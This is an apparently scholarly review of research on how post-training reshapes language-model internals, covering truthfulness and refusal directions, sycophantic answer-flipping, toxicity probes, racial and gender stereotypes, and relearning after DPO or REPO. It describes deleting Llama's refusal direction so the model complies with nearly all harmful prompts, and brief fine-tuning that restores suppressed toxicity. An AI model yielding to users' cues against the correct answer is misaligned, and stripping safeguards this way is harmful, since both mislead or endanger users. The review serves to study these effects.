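Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT version and with Instruct, Meta's released assistant. They gave each model true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and computed a truthfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions were very similar across the three models.

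They also tried the base model's probe on the tuned models, training on five sets of statements and testing on a sixth. On Instruct, it was between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better than Instruct's own probe. The differences were smaller on the SFT model. Their probe has no separate threshold to refit, so the result also suggests that tuning didn't shift the truthfulness scores much.

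Steering gave the same result. Du and colleagues added or subtracted the direction to flip a model's judgement between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured the resulting change as a fraction of the largest possible change. On statements about cities, the fraction was 0.88 with Instruct's own direction and 0.90 with the base direction. The two fractions differed by at most 0.04 on each of the six datasets.

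For refusal, they subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They deleted the resulting direction from the model's activations on harmful prompts to see whether the model stopped refusing, and added the direction on harmless prompts to see whether the model started refusing. The table gives the share of 100 responses that opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

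| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful prompts, own direction deleted | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts, base direction deleted | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless prompts, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

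Deleting the Instruct model's own refusal direction makes it comply with almost everything, while deleting the base model's direction has almost no effect. The two directions also have very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly to tuned models.

This is convincing for Instruct but less so for the SFT model, which refuses 85% of harmless requests when the base direction is added. The SFT model's own direction also has limited control over its refusals, since removing it leaves 79% of them. The base model refuses only 21% of harmful prompts, so its "refusal" direction may mostly encode the difference between harmful and harmless topics.

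Du and colleagues ran a related test on factual knowledge. When they replaced hidden states in a tuned model with those of the base model, the tuned model almost always recovered the right fact. The reverse replacement often failed. They concluded that tuned models can still use the old representations of facts but have also developed new ones. The same could realistically be true of toxicity, and a single probe score couldn't reveal it.

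These results don't carry over directly to toxicity, which tuning is supposed to eliminate. Developers want tuning to preserve or improve truthfulness and to strengthen refusal, so the results don't show whether a behaviour persists inside a model after tuning suppresses it.

### A bias that appears during tuning

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study "bias" in a different sense from the stereotypes measured by StereoSet. They ask models multiple-choice questions and add a cue that points to a wrong answer. The user might say "I think the answer is (C)", the prompt might contain an irrelevant fact, or a fake earlier turn might show the model already choosing the wrong option. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but follows the cue when it is added, and "resists" if it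 stays correct with the cue.

They compared the base and assistant versions of five model families. The base Llama-3.1-8B flipped on 11 of the 3,173 prompts where it either flipped or resisted, and the assistant version on 5,953 of 12,686, or 47%. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 showed the same pattern, but Qwen-2.5's base model flipped more often than its assistant version.

A model might encode a cue without acting on it, so Gupta and colleagues also probed the base models. Because base models rarely flip, their own responses provide too few examples to train a probe. The researchers instead labeled each prompt by whether the assistant version had flipped or resisted, ran the prompts through the base model, and tested whether the base model's activations distinguished the two groups.

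A probe could predict these flips just by detecting which questions are hard, because an assistant probably flips its answer more often when it is less certain. The control runs the same probe on the questions alone, with the cue removed from each prompt. Subtracting the control's AUC from the original probe's AUC leaves the part of the signal that comes from the cue.

In the four families other than Qwen, that part was between 0.01 and 0.09. The base models' AUC averaged 0.70 for an explicit suggestion from the user, compared with 0.54 for the control. For the five other kinds of cue that could be tested this way, it averaged 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the control. Base models seem to register a user's stated opinion and very little else. The average cosine similarity between the base and assistant directions was 0.04 to 0.10.

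Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain such low similarities, because directions for the same bias from different datasets had an average similarity of 0.47 in the assistant version of Llama. But the base directions depend on labels that describe another model's behaviour, so they would be weak even if the base model had its own tendency to follow cues.

Gupta and colleagues overstate their result when they say that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold, because they use different baselines for the base models and the assistants. They subtract the control without cues for the base models, but only the score of a random direction for the assistants (a lift of 0.20 to 0.31). Some of the assistants' signal may also come from question difficulty.

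The directions influence the assistants' answers. Subtracting the direction, at a strength that kept at least 90% of correct answers correct, repaired 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, while subtracting a random direction repaired fewer than 5%. Most flipped answers stayed flipped, so one direction captures only part of what makes the model follow a cue.

OLMo-2's developers released its intermediate checkpoints, which show when the change happened. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The average AUC of the directions was 0.755 after SFT and 0.759 in the final model, and the SFT directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones. DPO and a last round of reinforcement learning seem to have added little. This is one lineage of one model, but comparing only its base and final versions would wrongly attribute to preference tuning a change that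 happened during SFT.

### Toxicity probes before and after DPO

Wehner and Fritz come close to a matched comparison for toxicity, although their aim was to find out whether developers can use probes as a training signal without ruining the probes as detectors. They had the base version of Gemma-3-1B respond to toxic online comments, and trained probes to tell its toxic responses from its harmless ones. They then tuned the model with DPO, choosing the preferred and rejected responses with either a text classifier, as is usual, or the probes. Before tuning, 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

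| DPO pairs chosen by | Toxic responses after DPO | AUC of held-out probes from before DPO | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After ordinary DPO, probes trained before tuning still worked fairly well, and retrained probes did worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tuning had moved toxicity to a new direction, because the retrained probes should then have picked up that direction and outperformed the old ones.

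The most likely explanation is a shortage of toxic examples. At a toxicity rate of 11%, another 500 training examples would include only about 55 toxic responses. If Wehner and Fritz computed AUC on the same 100 responses they used for the toxicity rate, only 11 of them were toxic. By Hai and Li's formula, the AUC of even a guessing probe would then vary by about 0.09 from sample to sample. The whole gap between 0.866 and 0.770 could be noise, and Wehner and Fritz warn that their results are noisy and come from a single training run.

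Another problem is that each model produced its own test data. The toxic responses that remain after DPO may be milder or more ambiguous than those before it, and so harder to classify even if the model's representation is unchanged. Running the same texts through both models would avoid this.

All three kinds of training in the table cut toxicity by at least a third, but the retrained probes' AUC ranges from 0.770 to 0.992. Decodability after tuning depended heavily on how Wehner and Fritz chose the pairs, and the model with the lowest AUC was only slightly less toxic than the others. They say they can't tell whether DPO with probes eliminated the toxic processing or left it detectable behind harmless output, which is the question the suppression argument is meant to settle.

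They didn't train the usual sequence of base model, SFT and DPO. Their SFT models are a separate branch, tuned on toxic comments, which raised toxicity from 22% to 38%. For demographic stereotypes, nobody seems to have published probes on matched base, SFT and DPO checkpoints. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will choose a gender-stereotyped answer, but it compares ways of prompting, not stages of training. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) bases its claim about what alignment does to stereotypes on the models' answers. Sun and colleagues examine how base and tuned Llama 3 models represent race, but without an SFT checkpoint in between.

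The OLMo-2 checkpoints would be enough to fill this gap. Researchers could run one fixed set of toxic, stereotyped and neutral texts through the model at each training stage, apply both the probe trained on the base model and one newly trained at that stage, control for swear words and group names, and then steer every checkpoint with the base model's direction. A university lab could easily do this with a 7-billion-parameter model.

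## Racial and other stereotypes in tuned models

Insults use particular words, so one direction in the residual stream can stand for most of them. Stereotypes are harder to pin down. "Soft" and "determined" are both harmless words, and a model stereotypes only if it finds "soft" likelier after "girls" than after "boys". Take two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and let $\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{girls}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{boys}}$ be their last-layer residual streams. Ignoring the normalisation step before the output, the strength of the stereotype is the difference in log odds between the two sentences:

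$$S = (\mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{soft}} - \mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{determined}})\cdot(\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{girls}} - \mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{boys}})$$

Suppose tuning adds the same offset $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the last-layer residual stream for every prompt, the simplest form of the bypass that Lee and colleagues proposed for toxicity. The offset cancels in the second bracket, so $S$ doesn't change. This offset can make swear words rare after every prompt, but it can't make the model treat girls and boys alike. To do that, tuning would have to change how the model processes the group, or teach it to reject stereotyped statements it recognises. The toxicity findings therefore don't automatically apply to stereotypes.

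### Llama 3 on matched prompts

Sun and colleagues tested this for race with 9,232 matched implicit and explicit prompts. Each implicit prompt lists two words and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each one. The word lists cover weapons and everyday objects, guilt and innocence, and unpleasant and pleasant adjectives. Each prompt has four variants, which differ in wording and in the order of the words.

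| Llama 3 70B | Base | Tuned | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotyped pairing | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Implicit: makes the stereotyped pairing | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

Tuning lowered explicit bias by about 41 percentage points but raised implicit bias by about 27, from a base of about 64%. If tuning had only hidden the base model's associations, implicit bias should have stayed near that level or fallen.

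Better instruction-following could explain part of the rise. Base models often do list-filling tasks badly, and a model that answers erratically scores near 50% whatever it associates with the words. Sun and colleagues also used each model's most likely answer, so a tuned model with a slight but steady leaning would make the same pairing nearly every time. Comparing the probabilities the base and tuned models give to each pairing would show whether the association itself grew.

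The tuned model seems to treat the ambiguous prompt as a question about colours. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the model made the stereotyped pairing 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%. When instructed to consider black and white purely as colours, it made that pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as with no instruction.

English links the colour black with gloom and death in phrases that have nothing to do with people, so some of the 91.4% may reflect an association with the colour. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is sensible for judging harm, since the reader can't tell which sense of "black" produced the pairing, but it is less useful for deciding whether a racial stereotype survived tuning.

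### How the tuned model encodes "black"

For their patching test, Sun and colleagues turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They inserted its activations for "black" and "white" from a word-pairing prompt into a question, put to the same model, about whether a word refers to race or colour. They then averaged the changes in the probability of each answer over layers and combined them into a race-blind score:

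$$r_{\mathrm{blind}} = \Delta P_{\mathrm{color}} - \Delta P_{\mathrm{race}}$$

A positive score means that the activations push the model towards "color", and a negative one means that they push it towards "race".

| Source of the activations (Llama 3 8B) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairing with "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, with the instruction to read them as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
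| Word pairing with names | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Explicit statement with "black" and "white" | −0.051 | 0.005 |
| Explicit statement with names | −0.042 | −0.334 |

In the tuned model, the ambiguous prompt scores the same as the one about colours, and their scores are strongly correlated across layers (0.944). The names score far on the other side. The tuned model can therefore represent race, but it mostly doesn't do so in the ambiguous prompt.

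This pattern fits reorganisation better than simple suppression. Suppression would leave the base model's encoding in place and block its effect on the answer, so the model would still encode race as strongly for "black" in a word-pairing prompt but make fewer stereotyped pairings. Sun and colleagues found a weaker encoding of race and more stereotyped pairings. Removal doesn't fit either, because the names produce a strong race signal.

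They suggest that tuning both suppressed stereotypes and reorganised how the model encodes prompts. On this account, the model learned to avoid biased answers when it represents race, but ambiguous prompts that it now encodes as being about colour do not trigger that safeguard.

The weak point is the base model's scores, which are close to zero for every kind of prompt. Sun and colleagues read this as a sign that the base model represents race and colour about equally. But it scores names like DeShawn (−0.038) almost the same as words it has just been told are colours (−0.022), and a model trained on web text surely encodes a first name differently from a colour. The base model may simply be bad at answering the race-or-colour question, in which case its scores are little evidence of how it encodes race and colour. Inserting its activations into the question put to the tuned model would avoid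 this problem, because the tuned model would then interpret both models' activations.

A second method, SelfIE, has a similar weakness. This technique, from an earlier study, inserts an activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe it in words. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with examples from the 70B models. On implicit prompts, the tuned model gave 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions of "black" and "white" than the base model. On explicit prompts, where race is the obvious subject, it still gave 60% fewer (about 52 against 130 on average). But the tuned model wrote these descriptions itself, and its training may have made it less likely to write about race in general. Some of the drop could therefore occur without any change in the activations.

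### Putting race back in

To test whether the tuned 8B model makes stereotyped pairings because it fails to represent "black" and "white" as races, Sun and colleagues saved its activations for the phrase "Race: black and white." and used them to replace the activations for "black" and "white" in word-pairing prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The pairing of black with weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, with unpleasant adjectives from 100% to 75%, and with guilt from 100% to 82.5%. Replacing activations in early layers reduced bias the most, and replacing them after layer 18 had almost no effect.

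The experiment lacks a control that inserts activations from an unrelated sentence. Any foreign activation could disturb the task and push the model towards 50%, the same direction as the result. Inserting the activations for "Color: black and white." would be a good test, since they should not change implicit bias.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Implicit bias fell to 42.3% when they trained only the first 20 layers and to 58.7% when they trained only the last 12. Explicit bias in the early-layer version fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. However, many of the training answers go beyond mentioning race to discuss unequal treatment and blame it on bias, so the model may have learned to be wary of the topic as well as to notice it. When they trained all layers, the model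 gave no clear answer in 16.8% of cases, up from 0.7%.

The 61.1% figure shows a gap in Sun and colleagues' explanation. After tuning, the 70B model rejects explicit stereotypes, but the 8B model agrees with most of them. The race-blind scores and the interventions come from the 8B model, where the proposed safeguard hardly works on explicit statements. The explanation might still hold for the 70B model, where it would matter more, but they didn't run the patching test on that model.

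### Inferring hidden associations from answers

Sun and colleagues started from a gap that other researchers had already reported between implicit and explicit tests. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared how language models judge speakers of African American English and Standard American English when nobody mentions race. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5 expressed much more positive stereotypes than GPT-3 when African Americans were named, but the stereotypes it expressed in response to dialect did not visibly improve. Hofmann and colleagues infer that data filtering and human feedback remove overt racism, while covert racism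 passes from the training data into the model unhindered.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the implicit association test from psychology. According to *Redirected, Not Removed*, they found widespread implicit bias in models that pass explicit tests. Sun and colleagues based their prompts on Bai and Wang's study.

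*Redirected, Not Removed* (April 2026) makes the boldest version of the argument, that safety training suppresses stereotyped answers "while leaving the underlying stereotypical associations intact". It reports using about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion, accent and party politics. The prompts cover seven tasks, ranging from explicit to implicit. In Decision Making, the model chooses which of two people should get a role or resource. In QA Plausibility, it judges which of two sentences makes more sense. In Long-Form Generation, it writes a short comparison of two groups. In the other four, it finishes sentences, fills in blanks, continues stories and assigns people to jobs. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model made the stereotyped choice, so refusals don't count.

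| Model | Explicit average | Implicit average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.533 | 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.848 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.731 | 0.604 |
| Grok-4.1, without reasoning | 0.908 | 0.785 |
| Grok-4.1, with reasoning | 0.886 | 0.818 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.783 | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.643 | 0.717 |

Four of the seven models have higher average stereotype scores on explicit tasks than on implicit ones, although the abstract says that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. The largest gap that the study highlights also contradicts the abstract, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on Decision Making, an explicit task, and 0.57 on Sentence Completion, an implicit one. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the claim best, with 0.16 on QA Plausibility and 0.99 on Fill-in-the-Blank, but even it scored 0.91 on Decision Making.

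The averages are also hard to compare. One implicit task offers a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant option, so random choice would score about 0.33, and every model scored below 0.39. Fill-in-the-Blank raises the average again, because every model scored 0.99 or more. For example, it lists castes, asks which fits a person "considered pure and sacred", and tells the model to choose the most logical option. Someone who opposes the caste system would also choose Brahmin, the highest caste, because that is the stereotype. The task probably measures whether a model knows the stereotype, and no developer would want tuning to erase that knowledge.

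On Fill-in-the-Blank, models refused 13.6% of prompts that attached negative descriptions to a race but only 3.4% of those that attached positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. The models had evidently learned to be more cautious about negative descriptions than positive ones. Still, they answered most prompts of both kinds, nearly always with the stereotyped choice.

The study has no base models, so it can't show what tuning changed. It treats Grok as a less aligned comparison because Grok rarely refuses, but that judgment is based on the same answers the comparison is supposed to explain. The study also doesn't examine activations or weights. Its results show that stereotyped answers depend on the task, and one possible reason is that the underlying associations remain intact after tuning.

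Two other studies suggest that the explicit–implicit gap depends on how researchers phrase the question. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models often chose different pronouns when the prompt made clear that the task was about gender, though Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it only showed text written in it, the opposite of what the earlier dialect research would suggest. Its prompts named the dialect but not the speaker's race, which may be why the models did less to avoid biased answers.

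### Comparing base and tuned models

Studies that test both a base model and its tuned version can at least show whether the pattern of stereotypes changed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured gender bias across occupations and found that instruction tuning partly reduced it. But the biases of base and tuned models had a correlation above 0.98, so the study concludes that tuning doesn't substantially change them.

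A correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, however. If three occupations had gender gaps of 40, 20 and 10 points before tuning and 20, 10 and 5 after, the correlation would be exactly 1 even though tuning had halved every gap. The result is still good evidence that tuned models rank occupations by gender much as their base models do. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found the same for expertise scores on prompts that combine a demographic group with an occupation. Tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged.

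A shared order would be expected if tuning only weakened existing associations, but other tests show associations changing direction. *SPAGBias* (2026) examined which gender models associate with particular places. The base Llama 3 8B strongly associated every public space with men, while the tuned version associated some of them with women. Both were far from neutral. Weakening the old associations could not produce that reversal, since it could only bring the preference for men closer to zero.

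The strongest evidence that tuning reduces stereotypes comes from *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), which asked models to recommend jobs for people of different genders and countries. Instruction-tuned models had the lowest bias by a wide margin, and the study concludes that tuning mitigates "structural inequalities" as well as surface bias. But the base models produced only about a tenth as many recommendations. The bias measures compare the distributions of jobs between groups, and two small samples from the same distribution usually differ more than two large ones, so the base models' bias may be overstated. Comparing equal numbers of recommendations from each model would show how much of the reduction is real.

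### Which stage of training is responsible

All these comparisons mix the effects of SFT, preference tuning and whatever else the developer did. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) separated the stages in four small models, three from the Pythia family and the original Llama-7B. They trained each model on preferred answers from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then applied either DPO or PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. After each stage, they measured the models' agreement with DecodingTrust's 1,152 stereotyped statements.

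Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from less than 0.4 to more than 0.8, mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users. Alternatively, the base models may often have failed to answer. Only a yes counted as biased, so a model that learned to answer clearly could score higher without changing its associations. Later models are much better at rejecting such statements, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that SFT can have a larger effect than the preference tuning that follows it.

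*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of preference tuning by applying DPO directly to the base versions of Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, using only the harmlessness part of the same kind of data. It tested the models every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell to near zero in the 3B model and fell more slowly in the 1B model, while implicit bias stayed within a fixed range in both. This is the cleanest evidence that preference tuning alone can lower explicit bias without lowering implicit bias.

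How much it says about persistence depends on how strong the implicit bias was to begin with. In the implicit test, the model picks two names from a shuffled list of ten, five from each group, and the answer counts as stereotyped only if both picks match the stereotype. A model that picked at random would do this with probability

$$\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{5}{9} \approx 0.28$$

In the same study, six large tuned models scored between 0.27 and 0.46 on race, so some showed no racial bias by this measure. They scored between 0.73 and 1.00 on gender and occupation, which indicates clear stereotyping. Zhao and colleagues found that smaller models have less implicit bias. If the 1B and 3B models started near 0.28, the flat line during DPO would mean there was little bias to remove.

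The study also found that the gap between the two kinds of test can appear without tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B averaged about 0.03 on the explicit test and 0.72 on the implicit one. The tuned version averaged 0.21 and 0.68 over the six categories of stereotype. At that size, the gap was wider before tuning than after, so it isn't a reliable sign that preference tuning has suppressed stereotypes.

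More recent work uses OLMo 3, whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, found that age bias worsened significantly at SFT and hardly changed during DPO or the final round of reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that they studied only one model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of bias, a model's habit of repeating one answer when many would be acceptable, and found that the habits that survived rewording mostly came from pretraining. DPO can also introduce new preferences. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options appeared at the DPO stage in one OLMo 3.1 model, but not in a related model whose DPO pairs ranked the quality of reasoning.

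### Why DPO can leave a preference where it found it

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a controlled experiment with political opinions, which are easier to manipulate than stereotypes. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They ran SFT on Llama-3.1-8B eleven times, each time with a different mixture of the two sides' answers. Counting only the questions where a model matched either side, the resulting models agreed with the Democratic majority on between 0% and 99% of them. They then trained each model again, with either SFT or DPO, on new mixtures.

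A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version close to 50%, wherever it had started. DPO on a balanced mixture left each version close to its starting point. DPO brought an extreme version back to 50% only when the mixture clearly favoured the other side.

The closed-form solution for preference tuning predicts this. Suppose a share $p$ of the comparisons for some question favours answer $a$ over answer $b$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so at the optimum

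$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 0.5, the last term is zero and the optimum is the starting model, so its original preference remains. Under SFT, the optimal model gives answer $a$ with probability $p$ regardless of the starting model. If the starting model favours $b$ by 99 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 61% of the comparisons must favour $a$ for DPO to make the two answers equally likely.

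The same reasoning probably applies to stereotypes. Ordinary preference data contains many pairs in which people reject an openly racist answer and few, if any, about which name goes with which job. Where such pairs are missing or evenly split, the objective doesn't push the model away from what it learned in pretraining and SFT. The people or programs that compare answers may even reinforce bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of how models treat dialect, cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate, on average, on text in African American English and often preferred the more standard version.

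*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested preference pairs that do address stereotypes. DPO on Llama 3 8B kept lowering the stereotype score as training went on, past the neutral value of 50, and could continue into reversed bias without careful control of the training. SFT on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples had trouble getting the score below 50. Both results follow from the formula. When every pair favours the anti-stereotyped answer, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, so training keeps pushing the score down. SFT on balanced examples settles at an even split.

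Implicit stereotypes therefore seem to survive ordinary preference tuning largely because the training pairs rarely mention them. DPO can change them substantially when the pairs are about them. These experiments measured only the model's output, so finding out whether such training deletes the association or only outweighs it in the answers would require examining the model's weights and activations.

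## What returns after further training

A model that retains the ability to write insults should relearn to write them faster than a model learning from scratch. Relearning tests rely on this idea. Researchers briefly train a tuned model on toxic text, or sometimes on harmless text, and measure how much of the old behaviour returns. Jain and colleagues saw such quick recoveries in their small models and called them "revival".

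Let $T_{\mathrm{base}}$ be a model's toxicity score before tuning, $T_{\mathrm{tuned}}$ its score after tuning, and $T_n$ its score after further training on $n$ examples. The share of the lost toxicity that returns is

$$R_n = \frac{T_n - T_{\mathrm{tuned}}}{T_{\mathrm{base}} - T_{\mathrm{tuned}}}$$

The share of lost toxicity that returns after further training isn't enough to show that the model kept any of it through tuning. Suppose tuning lowers a model's toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.20, and training on ten toxic examples raises it to 0.35, so half of the loss returns. If a model that had never written toxic text also went from 0.20 to 0.35 on the same examples, the test would only show how quickly language models learn to write toxic text. If that model reached just 0.22, most of the tuned model's recovery would have to come from something that tuning left behind.

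The informative quantity is therefore the difference between the two rises:

$$H_n = \big(T_n^{\mathrm{tuned}} - T_0^{\mathrm{tuned}}\big) - \big(T_n^{\mathrm{never}} - T_0^{\mathrm{never}}\big)$$

$H_n$ should be clearly positive when $n$ is small if preference tuning suppresses bias and toxicity, and about zero if it removes them. Nobody seems to have measured $H_n$ for DPO and toxicity.

### REPO tries to erase the difference between toxic and harmless text

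Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues came closest to testing relearning directly when they compared DPO with their own method, Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO). REPO uses the same kind of training pair as DPO, but it trains the model to produce the same residual stream vector after the last block for the harmless and the toxic continuation. The model computes its next-token scores directly from that vector, so if the vectors were identical, it would predict the same next words after either continuation.

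The first of REPO's two losses protects ordinary writing. For a harmless sequence $s_r$, it compares the tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of the frozen original at every token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_r}\left[\frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^t_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_r)\,\|\,\pi^t_\theta(s_r)\big)\right]$$

The second loss involves a discriminator, a small classifier that reads the last block's output at each token and estimates the probability $q_t$ that the token comes from a toxic sequence. With $d(s)=1$ for toxic sequences and 0 for harmless ones, its loss is

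$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dom}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_t \mathrm{BCE}\big(q_t(s),\,d(s)\big)\right]$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is minus the log of the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label. The discriminator learns to lower this loss while the language model learns to raise it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dom}}, \qquad \min_{\theta_d}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dom}}$$

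Here $\theta$ and $\theta_d$ are the weights of the language model and the discriminator, and $\alpha$ sets how much the protection of ordinary writing counts.

A standard result explains why this counts as erasure, at least in theory. If the discriminator could learn any function and saw equal numbers of toxic and harmless tokens, the lowest loss it could reach would be

$$\min_{\theta_d}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dom}} = \log 2 - \mathrm{JS}(P_{\mathrm{toxic}}, P_{\mathrm{harmless}})$$

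JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. A language model that raised this loss to $\log 2$ would therefore leave no information about toxicity in the last block's output. REPO's actual discriminator has one hidden layer of 16 units, so the language model is trained against only a fairly weak classifier.

### Ten toxic examples after DPO

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used each method to detoxify GPT-2 medium and the base version of Gemma-2B, training on Lee and colleagues' Wikipedia-based pairs. They then trained each detoxified model for three epochs on ten toxic continuations from the same dataset, repeated this three times with different random examples, and averaged the results. The table below gives Perspective scores on the 1,199 challenge prompts, and the last column gives $R_n$ calculated from those scores.

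| Model and method | Before tuning | After tuning | After ten toxic examples | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 25% |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 15% |

Training on ten toxic examples for three epochs, which is at most 30 updates, brought back nearly half of the toxicity that DPO had removed from GPT-2 medium. This would be well explained if DPO had only suppressed the toxicity, or if the model learns toxicity quickly, and another result in the same table suggests that quick learning plays a part. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a method that trains a model's activations on harmful text to point away from their original direction. It lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score to 0.332, but the ten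 toxic examples then raised it to 0.678. The model had scored only 0.513 before any tuning, so at least some of that toxicity was new, and part of the rise after DPO may be new too.

The simplest check would have been to train the untuned GPT-2 on the same ten examples. If its score had also risen by about 0.13, the rise after DPO would be little evidence of what DPO had left in place. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't report this check. They also had no model that had never learned toxic text, so $H_n$ is unknown for every method in the table. Similarly, Lee and colleagues didn't report amplifying the seven toxic neurons in the untuned model.

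The Gemma figures for DPO may be unreliable. In a second relearning test, which used harmless continuations, DPO's scores were identical to three decimal places to its scores after toxic training (0.304 on the challenge prompts and 0.169 on the training dataset's own prompts). Either both matches are coincidences or one set of numbers was copied over the other. If the toxic-training scores are the wrong ones, the 25% figure is also wrong.

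The GPT-2 experiment with harmless text tests the theory that tuned models slip back towards their pretraining behaviour whatever they train on next. The DPO-tuned model's toxicity score rose only from 0.224 to 0.237, which is 4% of the lost toxicity. However, the harmless examples were the same kind of text that DPO had taught the model to prefer, so they were more likely to maintain the tuning than to undo it. It is also unclear how many examples were used, because the paper reports 1,000 in the main text and 100 in the appendix.

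### Whether REPO erased anything

REPO is meant to erase toxicity, and its smaller shares in the table are consistent with that. Its models also ended up less toxic than DPO's in the study's other robustness tests, though sometimes only slightly. But a model can resist relearning for reasons other than erasure.

One possible explanation for REPO's advantage over DPO is that it changed the weights more. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for REPO than for DPO on both models, and REPO moved GPT-2's weights much further, particularly in the middle and late blocks. They cite earlier research in which larger weight changes made unlearning more robust. Brief retraining at a fixed learning rate moves the weights a roughly similar distance wherever it starts, so it undoes a smaller share of a larger change. Tuning DPO until its weights had moved as far as REPO's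 would show how much of the advantage comes from the erasure loss.

To test directly whether REPO erased the difference between toxic and harmless text, one would train a new probe on the REPO model's activations. If the difference were gone, the probe should do little better than chance. The study reports no such probe, but one of its ablations gives a reason to doubt that a probe would score near chance. GPT-2 small's toxicity score fell from 0.512 to 0.191 with REPO's two-layer discriminator, but only to 0.240 with a linear one. Since training against the weaker classifier left more toxicity in the output, a classifier stronger than REPO's might find information that REPO missed.

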